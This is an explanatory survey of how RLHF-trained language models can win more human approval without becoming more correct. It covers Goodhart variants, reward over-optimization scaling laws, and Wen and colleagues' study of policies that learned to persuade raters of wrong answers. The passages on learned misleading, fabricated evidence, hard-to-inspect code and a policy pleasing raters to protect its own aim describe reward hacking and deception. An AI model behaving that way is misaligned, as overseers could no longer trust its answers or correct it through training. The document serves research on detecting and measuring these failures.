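# When human approval rises faster than correctness in feedback training: rater exploitation or ordinary Goodhart effects

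## Approval, correctness and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers use it as one stage in building chat models. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot easily write down a rule for one. The people judging make mistakes, however, and a model trained on their judgments sometimes wins their approval more often without being right more often. Researchers disagree about what this shows.

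The method has three steps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. First, paid raters read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, to predict those choices. The difference between two summaries' scores is the model's estimate of the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, so training on each choice raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the other's. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizing model so that its summaries scored higher. The model being trained is usually called the policy. The base policy is the same model before feedback training, and a checkpoint is a copy saved during training.

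In the last step, the policy receives scores from the reward model instead of the raters, and the reward model has learned from a limited set of examples. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy gives its own summaries a higher probability than the base policy would. The penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model has seen. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Researchers also use KL divergence to gauge optimization pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy toward high reward.

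RLHF is now one part of a larger process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Lambert also points out that the answer a rater prefers is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would therefore still not be a detector of correct answers.

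### Three quantities and two gaps

Training reward, human approval and correctness need separate names. Training reward is the signal that the optimizer raises, usually the reward model's score. Human approval is the share of outputs that raters judge correct. Correctness is the share that is correct by a trusted standard, such as an answer key or a full suite of software tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), still the central human study of the problem, drew this distinction.

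Measured approval depends on a cut-off. Wen and colleagues asked raters to choose among five levels of confidence in an output and counted it as approved only if the level was above 50 percent. An "unsure" rating counts as non-approval, so a policy can gain approval by moving raters from unsure to fairly confident, even if raters who firmly rejected its outputs don't change their minds.

Feedback training can open one gap between reward and approval and another between approval and correctness. In the first, the score keeps rising but people who look at the outputs do not like them any better. Lambert describes this as over-optimization, and it is comparatively easy to catch because a person who sees a bad output can reject it. In the second, raters like the outputs but are mistaken, and asking more people of the same kind will not expose the error. Stiennon and colleagues mention an early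 case from a previous project, in which hired labelers rated the summaries highly and researchers rated them poorly. In response, they instructed and monitored their own labelers closely. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

The dispute over misleading models concerns the gap between human approval and correctness. Training widens this gap only if the reward model learns an error from the original raters, the error carries over into the policy's outputs, and other raters who judge those outputs miss it.

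### What the gap is made of

Raters can approve an incorrect output or reject a correct one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Approval then has two sources, the correct outputs that raters accept and the incorrect ones that they let through:

approval = correctness × (1 − FNR) + (1 − correctness) × FPR

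Subtracting correctness from both sides leaves the approval–correctness gap:

gap = (1 − correctness) × FPR − correctness × FNR

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent expression for language models that act as judges, building on a correction that statisticians developed for diagnostic tests in the 1970s. The gap is positive when correctness is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and negative when it is above. In their example, a judge that approves 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the true figure is above.

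If raters have an FPR of 40 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, the gap at 50 percent correctness is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. If correctness falls to 40 percent, the gap becomes 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20, or 16 points. The gap grows because there are more wrong answers for the raters to misjudge, even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. The table compares this case with two others with the same starting point.

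| Case | Correctness | FPR | FNR | Approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10 points |
| More wrong answers | 40% | 40% | 20% | 56% | 16 points |
| Raters reject fewer right answers | 50% | 40% | 10% | 65% | 15 points |
| Raters approve more wrong answers | 50% | 50% | 20% | 65% | 15 points |

The last two rows have the same approval, correctness and gap. In one, the policy may have learned to explain its right answers more clearly, which is benign. In the other, its wrong answers have become harder to reject. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the gap alone, so a useful report also gives correctness, FPR and FNR.

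If error rates are fixed, a one-point change in correctness moves approval by 1 − FPR − FNR points, which is 0.4 in the worked case. As long as raters do better than chance, approval moves in the same direction as correctness and by less. The gap can widen when correctness falls, because approval falls too, but by less. Fixed error rates cannot make approval rise faster than correctness, or rise while correctness stays the same. When that pattern appears and is not a sampling accident, at least one of the error rates has changed.

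Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, apply the same accounting to gains from training. In their experiments a program that extracts and scores answers, which they call a reader, takes the place of the fallible rater, and human annotators supply the standard. They define net reader bias as the share of all responses that the reader wrongly credits minus the share that are right but get no credit. Those two shares are (1 − correctness) × FPR and correctness × FNR, so net reader bias is the gap under another name. It follows that:

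measured gain − human-judged gain = net reader bias after training − net reader bias before training

Chang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, using a strict scorer that accepted only a number following a four-hash marker. The score rose by 64.3 points. The annotators' judgments put the real gain at between 2.1 and 4.8 points, a range that reflects only the answers they left unresolved. With sampling error included, the real gain could have been zero or negative, but the score still rose by at least 34 points more than correctness did. Nearly all of that excess came from missed credit, meaning correct answers that the scorer had previously rejected because they lacked the marker. Missed credit fell by about 60 points as a share of all responses, while false credit for wrong answers hardly changed. Someone who saw only the two gains might wrongly suspect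 that the model had learned to fool its scorer. In another setting, with a larger Qwen model and harder problems, missed credit fell by 10 to 13 points and false credit rose by a little over 5. Chang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these components, so the contrast between the settings is only suggestive.

### What a series of checkpoints needs

Researchers follow the gap through training by comparing checkpoints at increasing optimization pressure. Every checkpoint has to answer the same questions, because questions differ in how hard they are to answer and how hard their answers are to check. Raters must not know which checkpoint they are judging, or their expectations about trained models will affect their approval. Each question also needs new raters at each checkpoint, because a person who sees a question a second time may judge the answer more accurately. Wen and colleagues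 let each rater see a question only once for this reason.

The standard of correctness has to come from somewhere other than the raters, because if the same people supply both approval and the standard, the gap is zero by construction. Where human judgment is unavoidable, Chang and colleagues offer a procedure to follow. Two annotators, working independently, recorded which answer each response committed to and locked that record before seeing the reference answer. They never learned which model had written the response. Automatic standards also have limits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which measures a "reward-correctness gap" for programs that check model outputs, treats its strict checker as a working proxy for correctness, not proof of it. An incomplete test suite passes some broken programs, which makes correctness look too high and the gap too small.

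Researchers also have to measure FPR and FNR again at each checkpoint. Lee and colleagues show that estimates from the base policy can be reused if a judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, but that condition fails in the case under dispute, where training may have changed how convincing the wrong answers are. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in a judge's error rates even between two ordinary models. On biology questions, one automatic judge's 1 − FPR − FNR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the less accurate one is better. Human raters may be more consistent than the automatic judges Fiedler studied, but this can't be assumed.

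The false positive rate (FPR) can also rise because the mix of wrong answers changes. If training teaches a policy to solve the easy questions, the remaining wrong answers are to hard questions, which raters also find harder to check, so the FPR goes up even if those answers have not changed. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the FPR only on questions that both the earlier and the later model got wrong, which allows a fairer comparison of how convincing the errors are. The gap formula, however, needs the FPR over all wrong answers at each checkpoint, so a careful study would report both. High correctness also leaves few wrong answers from which to estimate the FPR, with only 25 among 250 questions at 90 percent correctness.

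### Four ways a measure can fail

Much of the argument about the gap uses the vocabulary of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant's 2017 essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed further.

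In **regressional Goodhart**, a measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, and the true value is lower than the measured one. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Part of that reward usually comes from an error in the reward model that happens to favor the answer.

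In **extremal Goodhart**, optimization reaches outputs unlike those on which people established the measure, where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, in RLHF, the score keeps rising but the behavior stops matching human preferences as the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data.

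In **causal Goodhart**, a feature correlates with quality without producing it, and optimization increases the feature. Longer summaries often cover more, so a policy may gain approval through length alone. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained models wrote longer summaries. After controlling for length, they found that raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones roughly 65 percent of the time, about 5 percentage points less than without the control.

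In **adversarial Goodhart**, an agent with its own goal raises the measure when doing so serves that goal and not the measurer's. In feedback training, an example would be a policy that already had some aim and wrote what raters like so that training would leave the aim intact. Researchers dispute whether "adversarial" also covers a policy that merely adapts to its reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. An adversary, for instance, can push a system into the extreme region where a measure was never reliable. Finding an extremal effect in a training run therefore does not rule out exploitation of the raters.

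### The question and three explanations

If approval climbs across a well-run series of checkpoints while correctness stays flat and the false positive rate (FPR) rises, the policy may have learned to target weaknesses in its raters, or this could be the ordinary result of optimizing an imperfect measure. One possible explanation is noise and distribution shift. Selection favors outputs that the reward model and the raters happen to overrate, and training shifts the policy toward outputs they judge less reliably, without the policy gaining any skill at misleading people. A second is learned misleading, in which training has rewarded ways of getting wrong answers past a checker, such as fabricating evidence or writing code that is hard to inspect, and the policy now applies them to new questions. A third is amplified rater bias. Many raters err in the same direction, for example by overrating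 answers that sound supportive or confident, a tendency that Lambert links to flattery in chat models. The reward model picks up this shared preference, and optimization strengthens it in right and wrong answers alike.

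## The case that any imperfect measure produces such a gap

The explanation from noise and distribution shift is statistical. The higher an output scores, the more the score is likely to overrate it, so optimizing any imperfect measure widens the gap between the score and actual quality.

### What noise alone does

Call an output's true value X and the error in measuring it Z, so that the measure is M = X + Z. Take X and Z to be independent and normally distributed. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their model of regressional Goodhart and hold that nobody can avoid the effect by choosing a different inexact measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the true value to expect when the measure reads m:

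E[X | M = m] = E[X] + (m − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one is a linear function of the other, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Because Z is unrelated to X, the covariance of X and M is Var(X), and the variance of M is Var(X) + Var(Z). Each extra unit of the measure M therefore corresponds, on average, to Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) extra units of the true value X, and the rest is error.

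If both variances are 1 and both means are zero, the slope is one half. An output that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The gap doubles from 1 to 2 and keeps widening as the score rises, although the expected true value also rises. About one output in 13 scores above 2, and about one in 430 scores above 4. A more accurate measure slows the widening but doesn't stop it. With a noise variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8, so an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.2.

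A developer facing only this kind of noise should still pick the highest-scoring output, since it is also the best one in expectation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their own environment, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can determine how much to discount the scores. When the variances are equal, every score should be halved. This corrects the forecast of the output's quality, but the developer still picks the same output, with the same error in its original score.

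The formula assumes that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption while keeping both quantities normal. The slope becomes (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2Cov(X, Z)). Its numerator is the covariance between the true value and the measure, so the slope is positive whenever the two correlate positively among the base policy's outputs. In the normal case, such a measure stays helpful under any amount of optimization pressure. If the true value first rises and later falls, normally distributed error can't be the whole explanation.

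### From scores to verdicts

When raters either approve or reject each answer, approval cannot rise faster than correctness if their error rates stay fixed. Selecting the approved answers can make it rise faster because selection changes the error rates. Suppose that half of 100 answers are right and that raters have a false positive rate of 40 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. They approve 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Keeping only those 60, without changing any of them, raises correctness from 50 to 67 percent. If the raters would give the same verdicts again, approval rises from 60 to 100 percent, the gap grows from 10 points to 33, and the false positive rate rises from 40 to 100 percent.

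The gap disappears if new raters judge the 60 answers and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the first group. They approve 32 of the 40 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 67 percent, which is exactly the share that is correct. "Independent noise" in the regressional formula means error unrelated to the true value, but different raters' errors can still be related to each other. New raters show a gap between approval and correctness only if they repeat some of the first group's mistakes, which might happen because certain wrong answers are hard for anyone to check or because raters share a bias.

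### Gao and colleagues' simulated rater

Tracking human approval closely through training takes many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences by OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and recorded how the gold score changed.

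They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found a simple curve for each method of optimization:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast optimization raises the gold score early on, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Their values differ between methods. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

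Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (units based on natural logarithms). They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the results well. For reinforcement learning they ran a weaker check, fitting the curve to the early part of runs and extending it to the later part.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using the Goodhart taxonomy. The small reward model's score grew roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because noise of the kind in the formula cannot make the gold score fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits the idea that they score unfamiliar outputs more accurately. These are still interpretations of fitted curves. The slope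 comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory fit for the small reward models' own scores, and they note that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both policies, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. If skill at exploiting a reward model grew with general ability, the larger policy should have produced a wider gap. But the experiment covered only two sizes, and both policies were weak by current standards.

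The main limit of the study is that the gold model stands in for the raters. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between training reward and approval, and any mistake the gold model makes counts as truth. They print one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge," which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, the small reward model selected an answer about tornadoes, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The fall at n = 100 is the effect the study set out to measure. The score of 0.55 is an error by the gold model, which the study cannot detect.

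Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup left out a separate source of over-optimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They mentioned labelers who choose options that only appear to match their intent. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned that their curves might break down for models that could.

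The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and took GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Performance again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and in many runs it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the curve's exact shape is poor evidence about its cause. The smallest model deteriorated most. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so this agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that small reward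 models fail sooner.

### What fresh reward models can repair

If the fall comes from outputs that the reward model has never seen, developers can collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this practice. Split a run of total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k with a fresh reward model, and assume that α and β stay the same and that gains add up. The total is k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), or

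R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new term, βd log k, offsets part of the decay but does not change α. Fresh reward models should therefore reduce the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part. Each further round also adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulating the raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at that divergence, and the gap between the gold and proxy scores had narrowed. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and every design left some over-optimization. Keeping all earlier labels worked best, but reward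 models trained only on the newest labels also improved on the first round, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole improvement.

These results match the direction of Gao and colleagues' prediction more than its details. In their formula, each round continues where the last one ended, but Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the base policy every time. When they continued from the latest policy instead, gains did not simply add up. The policy over-optimized early and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

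### Why the true value can fall

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, extremal Goodhart can arise in two ways. A reward model may be too simple, with errors that are negligible on ordinary outputs but large on unusual ones. Or the relation between measure and goal may itself be different for unusual outputs, so that even a perfect fit to data from ordinary ones would mislead. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

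The shape of the error distribution also matters. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so very large errors are rare but not negligibly so. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful than it.

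A policy can raise its average reward by occasionally producing outputs that the reward greatly overrates. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, which is less than for best-of-2. The other 99 percent of outputs are unchanged, so true value hardly moves. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, gives almost no protection here. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without bound if error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit.

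They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and those that one reward model gave to text from a chat model were approximately normal. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences with modest scores, which the chat model would almost never write. Producing the best of them 1 percent of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise average reward by a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

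El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by asking what happens when someone keeps only the outputs that score highest on the measure. When the error is normally distributed, the measure's correlation with the goal weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When the goal is limited to a range and the error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the goal, then returns it to its level without selection. They estimate that in this case, even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

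The upper limit matters because answers to factual questions are usually either right or wrong. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are right, and raters' impression of each answer equals 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, plus an error. Bayes' rule then gives the share of right answers among those that leave the same impression.

| Distribution of the error | Impression of 2 | Impression of 5 | Impression of 20 |
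|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 82% right | 99% right | almost 100% right |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% right | 73% right | 73% right |
| Power law, exponent 3.5, minimum 1 | 92% right | 69% right | 54% right |

If raters approve every answer that leaves an impression of 2 or more, the gap is 100 percent minus these figures. Strong selection closes the gap when error is normal, holds it at 27 points when error is exponential, and widens it from 8 points to 46 when error follows a power law. So the claim that noise always produces an ever-wider gap is true of scores without an upper limit but not of right-or-wrong answers, where a lasting gap requires error with thicker tails than the normal distribution, a shift to unfamiliar outputs, or questions the base policy hardly ever answers correctly.

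Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such outcomes into four classes. In the best one, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In a "benign" effect, the measure's correlation with the goal fades among top outputs, but the goal still reaches its maximum, as in the first row of the table. In a "weak" effect the goal does not reach its maximum, and in a "strong" one it falls to its minimum. In their example of a strong effect, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse outputs, so selecting for a high measure brings in bad outputs.

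Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and true quality also caused the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, since the reward models Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed. In a milder case they describe, the error averages zero at every level of quality but occurs only among middling outputs. Under strict selection, nearly all the top scores then belong to middling outputs, and the true value stops improving.

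The statistical explanation starts to overlap with rater exploitation here. If a policy had learned to disguise its wrong answers, large positive errors would be concentrated on bad outputs, making error statistically dependent on value. The theorems apply however that dependence arose, so they can't be used to identify its cause.

Theorists also disagree about how alarming the general result is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the conditions for benign outcomes are so narrow that developers should treat strong failure as the plausible default, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point it will begin. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more balanced result. A sufficiently capable agent that pursues a stand-in for the real goal ends up below the starting level unless the stand-in carries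 an astronomical amount of information, but with sufficiently limited optimization, some stand-in does better than no optimization. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 suggests that developers can sometimes predict the course of the decline. But they had a gold score to fit, and Maier and colleagues' point is much harder to answer where no trusted standard exists.

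### How much the comparisons can support

A recent result ties the limit on true gains to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as a selection problem. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer knows about these rewards only through M pairwise comparisons. They proved that a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most

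σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Two separate limits produce this expression. Moving K nats from the base policy cannot raise the average of a normal reward by more than σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer can do no better than find the best of those that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log N). Ignoring constants, gains scale as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no further information to exploit, and pushing harder risks over-optimizing the reward model.

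Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, then measured the best gold score reachable by selecting among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Plain log M fitted practically as well for the smallest reward model, which is unsurprising because multiplying M by 500 raises √log M by only 40 percent, and the two curves look alike over so short a range.

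So the true reward behaves as if someone were using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws. This doesn't require the policy to model its judge. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and policy tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed pool from the base policy. They leave human preferences and policy training for later work. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to produce kinds of answers that the pool never contained, and these might include answers that mislead raters.

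Their proof also qualifies the idea that every imperfect measure overstates. It uses a reward model that assigns each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, which builds in the Bayesian discount. Under the model's assumptions, the average reward it predicts for the policy equals the average the policy earns, no matter how few comparisons there were. Sparse data limits the gain but creates no gap. A gap appears when the measure is not discounted for uncertainty. Ordinary reward models may omit this discount, and so may human raters when they judge an unusually impressive answer.

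### What this explanation predicts

If noise and distribution shift are enough to explain the gap, its size should depend mainly on optimization pressure and the quality of the feedback. More comparisons, larger reward models and fresh labels should narrow it. A more capable policy should not widen it much at the same pressure, and best-of-n sampling should produce a gap similar to that of a trained policy. The wrong answers that win approval should either be kinds the base policy already wrote occasionally or be plainly unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

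Most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated raters and therefore concerns the gap between reward and approval. The prediction about fresh labels needs amending for the gap between approval and correctness. Fresh labels correct reward model errors that raters would catch. But if raters approve a wrong answer, a new reward model trained on their judgments learns to reward it, and further labeling can entrench the mistake.

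The explanation also leaves out where the error comes from. A lucky turn of phrase, a fabricated source and a program too tangled to inspect all count as Z in the formula. Z can be large because selection happened to pick an overrated answer, or because training taught the policy to produce such answers reliably. Distinguishing these two cases requires human raters, an independent standard of correctness, and a close comparison of the content of the policy's wrong answers before and after training.

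## The case that training teaches models to mislead raters

Wen and colleagues made this comparison with human raters and presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on a reward designed to be gamed, so skeptics could doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. Wen and colleagues therefore used what they regarded as a standard RLHF pipeline and looked for "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry), in which a model gets better at convincing people it is right without being right more often.

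They expected that a policy that learns to use rhetoric to score higher with its reward model might also persuade people it never encountered in training. They call this a consequence of Goodhart's law, so their account offers a mechanism for the law, not an alternative to it.

### How the study worked

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the policy had to choose one and write an argument for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

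The researchers first fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, a Llama 2 model on 531 example answers with arguments and a DeepSeek-Coder model on 2,148 programs. They then trained these base policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.

Two of the three training rewards were for question answering. One was a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their arguments. The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

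For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by running simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest APPS tests, meaning the two that the base policy's programs passed most often. The results of this check had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. The full test suite had a lower correlation with human judgments, at 0.49. The substitute thus imitates hurried programmers fairly well, but the researchers built the raters' weakness into the reward themselves, so the programming experiment can't show that a reward model would have learned it from human data.

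The raters for question answering were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, but most people would need far longer than that to read it, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had originally hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming. They dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the original group.

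For each dataset, raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions. Both policies were right on 100 of these, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers weighted the results to match how often each case occurred overall.

### What the raters approved

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed. The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, counting both incorrect answers accepted and correct answers rejected.

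| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that correctness fell from about 52 percent to about 50 under the general reward. Guessing between two options would give 50 percent. They argue that truncated inputs kept correctness from rising, and they describe a failed partial replication.

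The false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong. The question-answering items had only two options, so both policies must have chosen the same wrong answer, and raters saw the same false claim defended by two arguments. Under the general reward, raters accepted that claim 47 percent of the time with the base policy's argument and 70 percent with the trained policy's. Harder questions or more tempting answers can't explain that difference. The programming comparison is less controlled, because two wrong programs for the same problem can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

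The error rate helps show where the extra approval came from. It is the share of outputs that were wrong but approved plus the share that were right but rejected, and the approval–correctness gap is the first share minus the second. If correctness stayed exactly flat in programming, the share that was wrong but approved rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, and the share that was right but rejected did not change. The same calculation for the general reward gives 8 points more wrongly approved and 1 point fewer wrongly rejected. For the task-specific reward, it gives 11 points more wrongly approved and 5 points more wrongly rejected, and raters ended up less accurate than chance. A small change in correctness would shift each figure by half as much. A policy that had only learned to give clearer explanations should also have raised approval of its right answers, and there is little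 sign of that.

These figures come from modest samples. Treating the two sets of 250 outputs as independent, with about half of them right, the 95 percent margin on a difference in correctness is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 250) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 points. "Flat" correctness is therefore compatible with a real gain or loss of several points. Comparing the policies on the same questions should narrow this margin, while the weighting may widen it. Scoring more questions automatically would reduce the uncertainty about correctness at little cost, but approval requires people. By the same rough calculation, the 6-point gain in approval could be chance, the 9.4-point gain is borderline and the 14.3-point gain is not easily explained by chance.

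The rise in the false positive rate is better supported, although it rests on only about 100 questions per setting. The rate rose by 18 to 24 points, and the corresponding margin of error is roughly 13 points. That margin assumes every verdict is independent, which is optimistic because ten people supplied all the programming verdicts.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result by comparing each rater's error rate on the two policies. The error rate was higher on the trained policy for 76 percent of raters under the general reward, 71 percent under the task-specific reward and 90 percent in programming. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, as one might expect with ten raters.

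The raters did not become careless either. Those judging answers used the full three minutes for both policies. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. They still made more mistakes.

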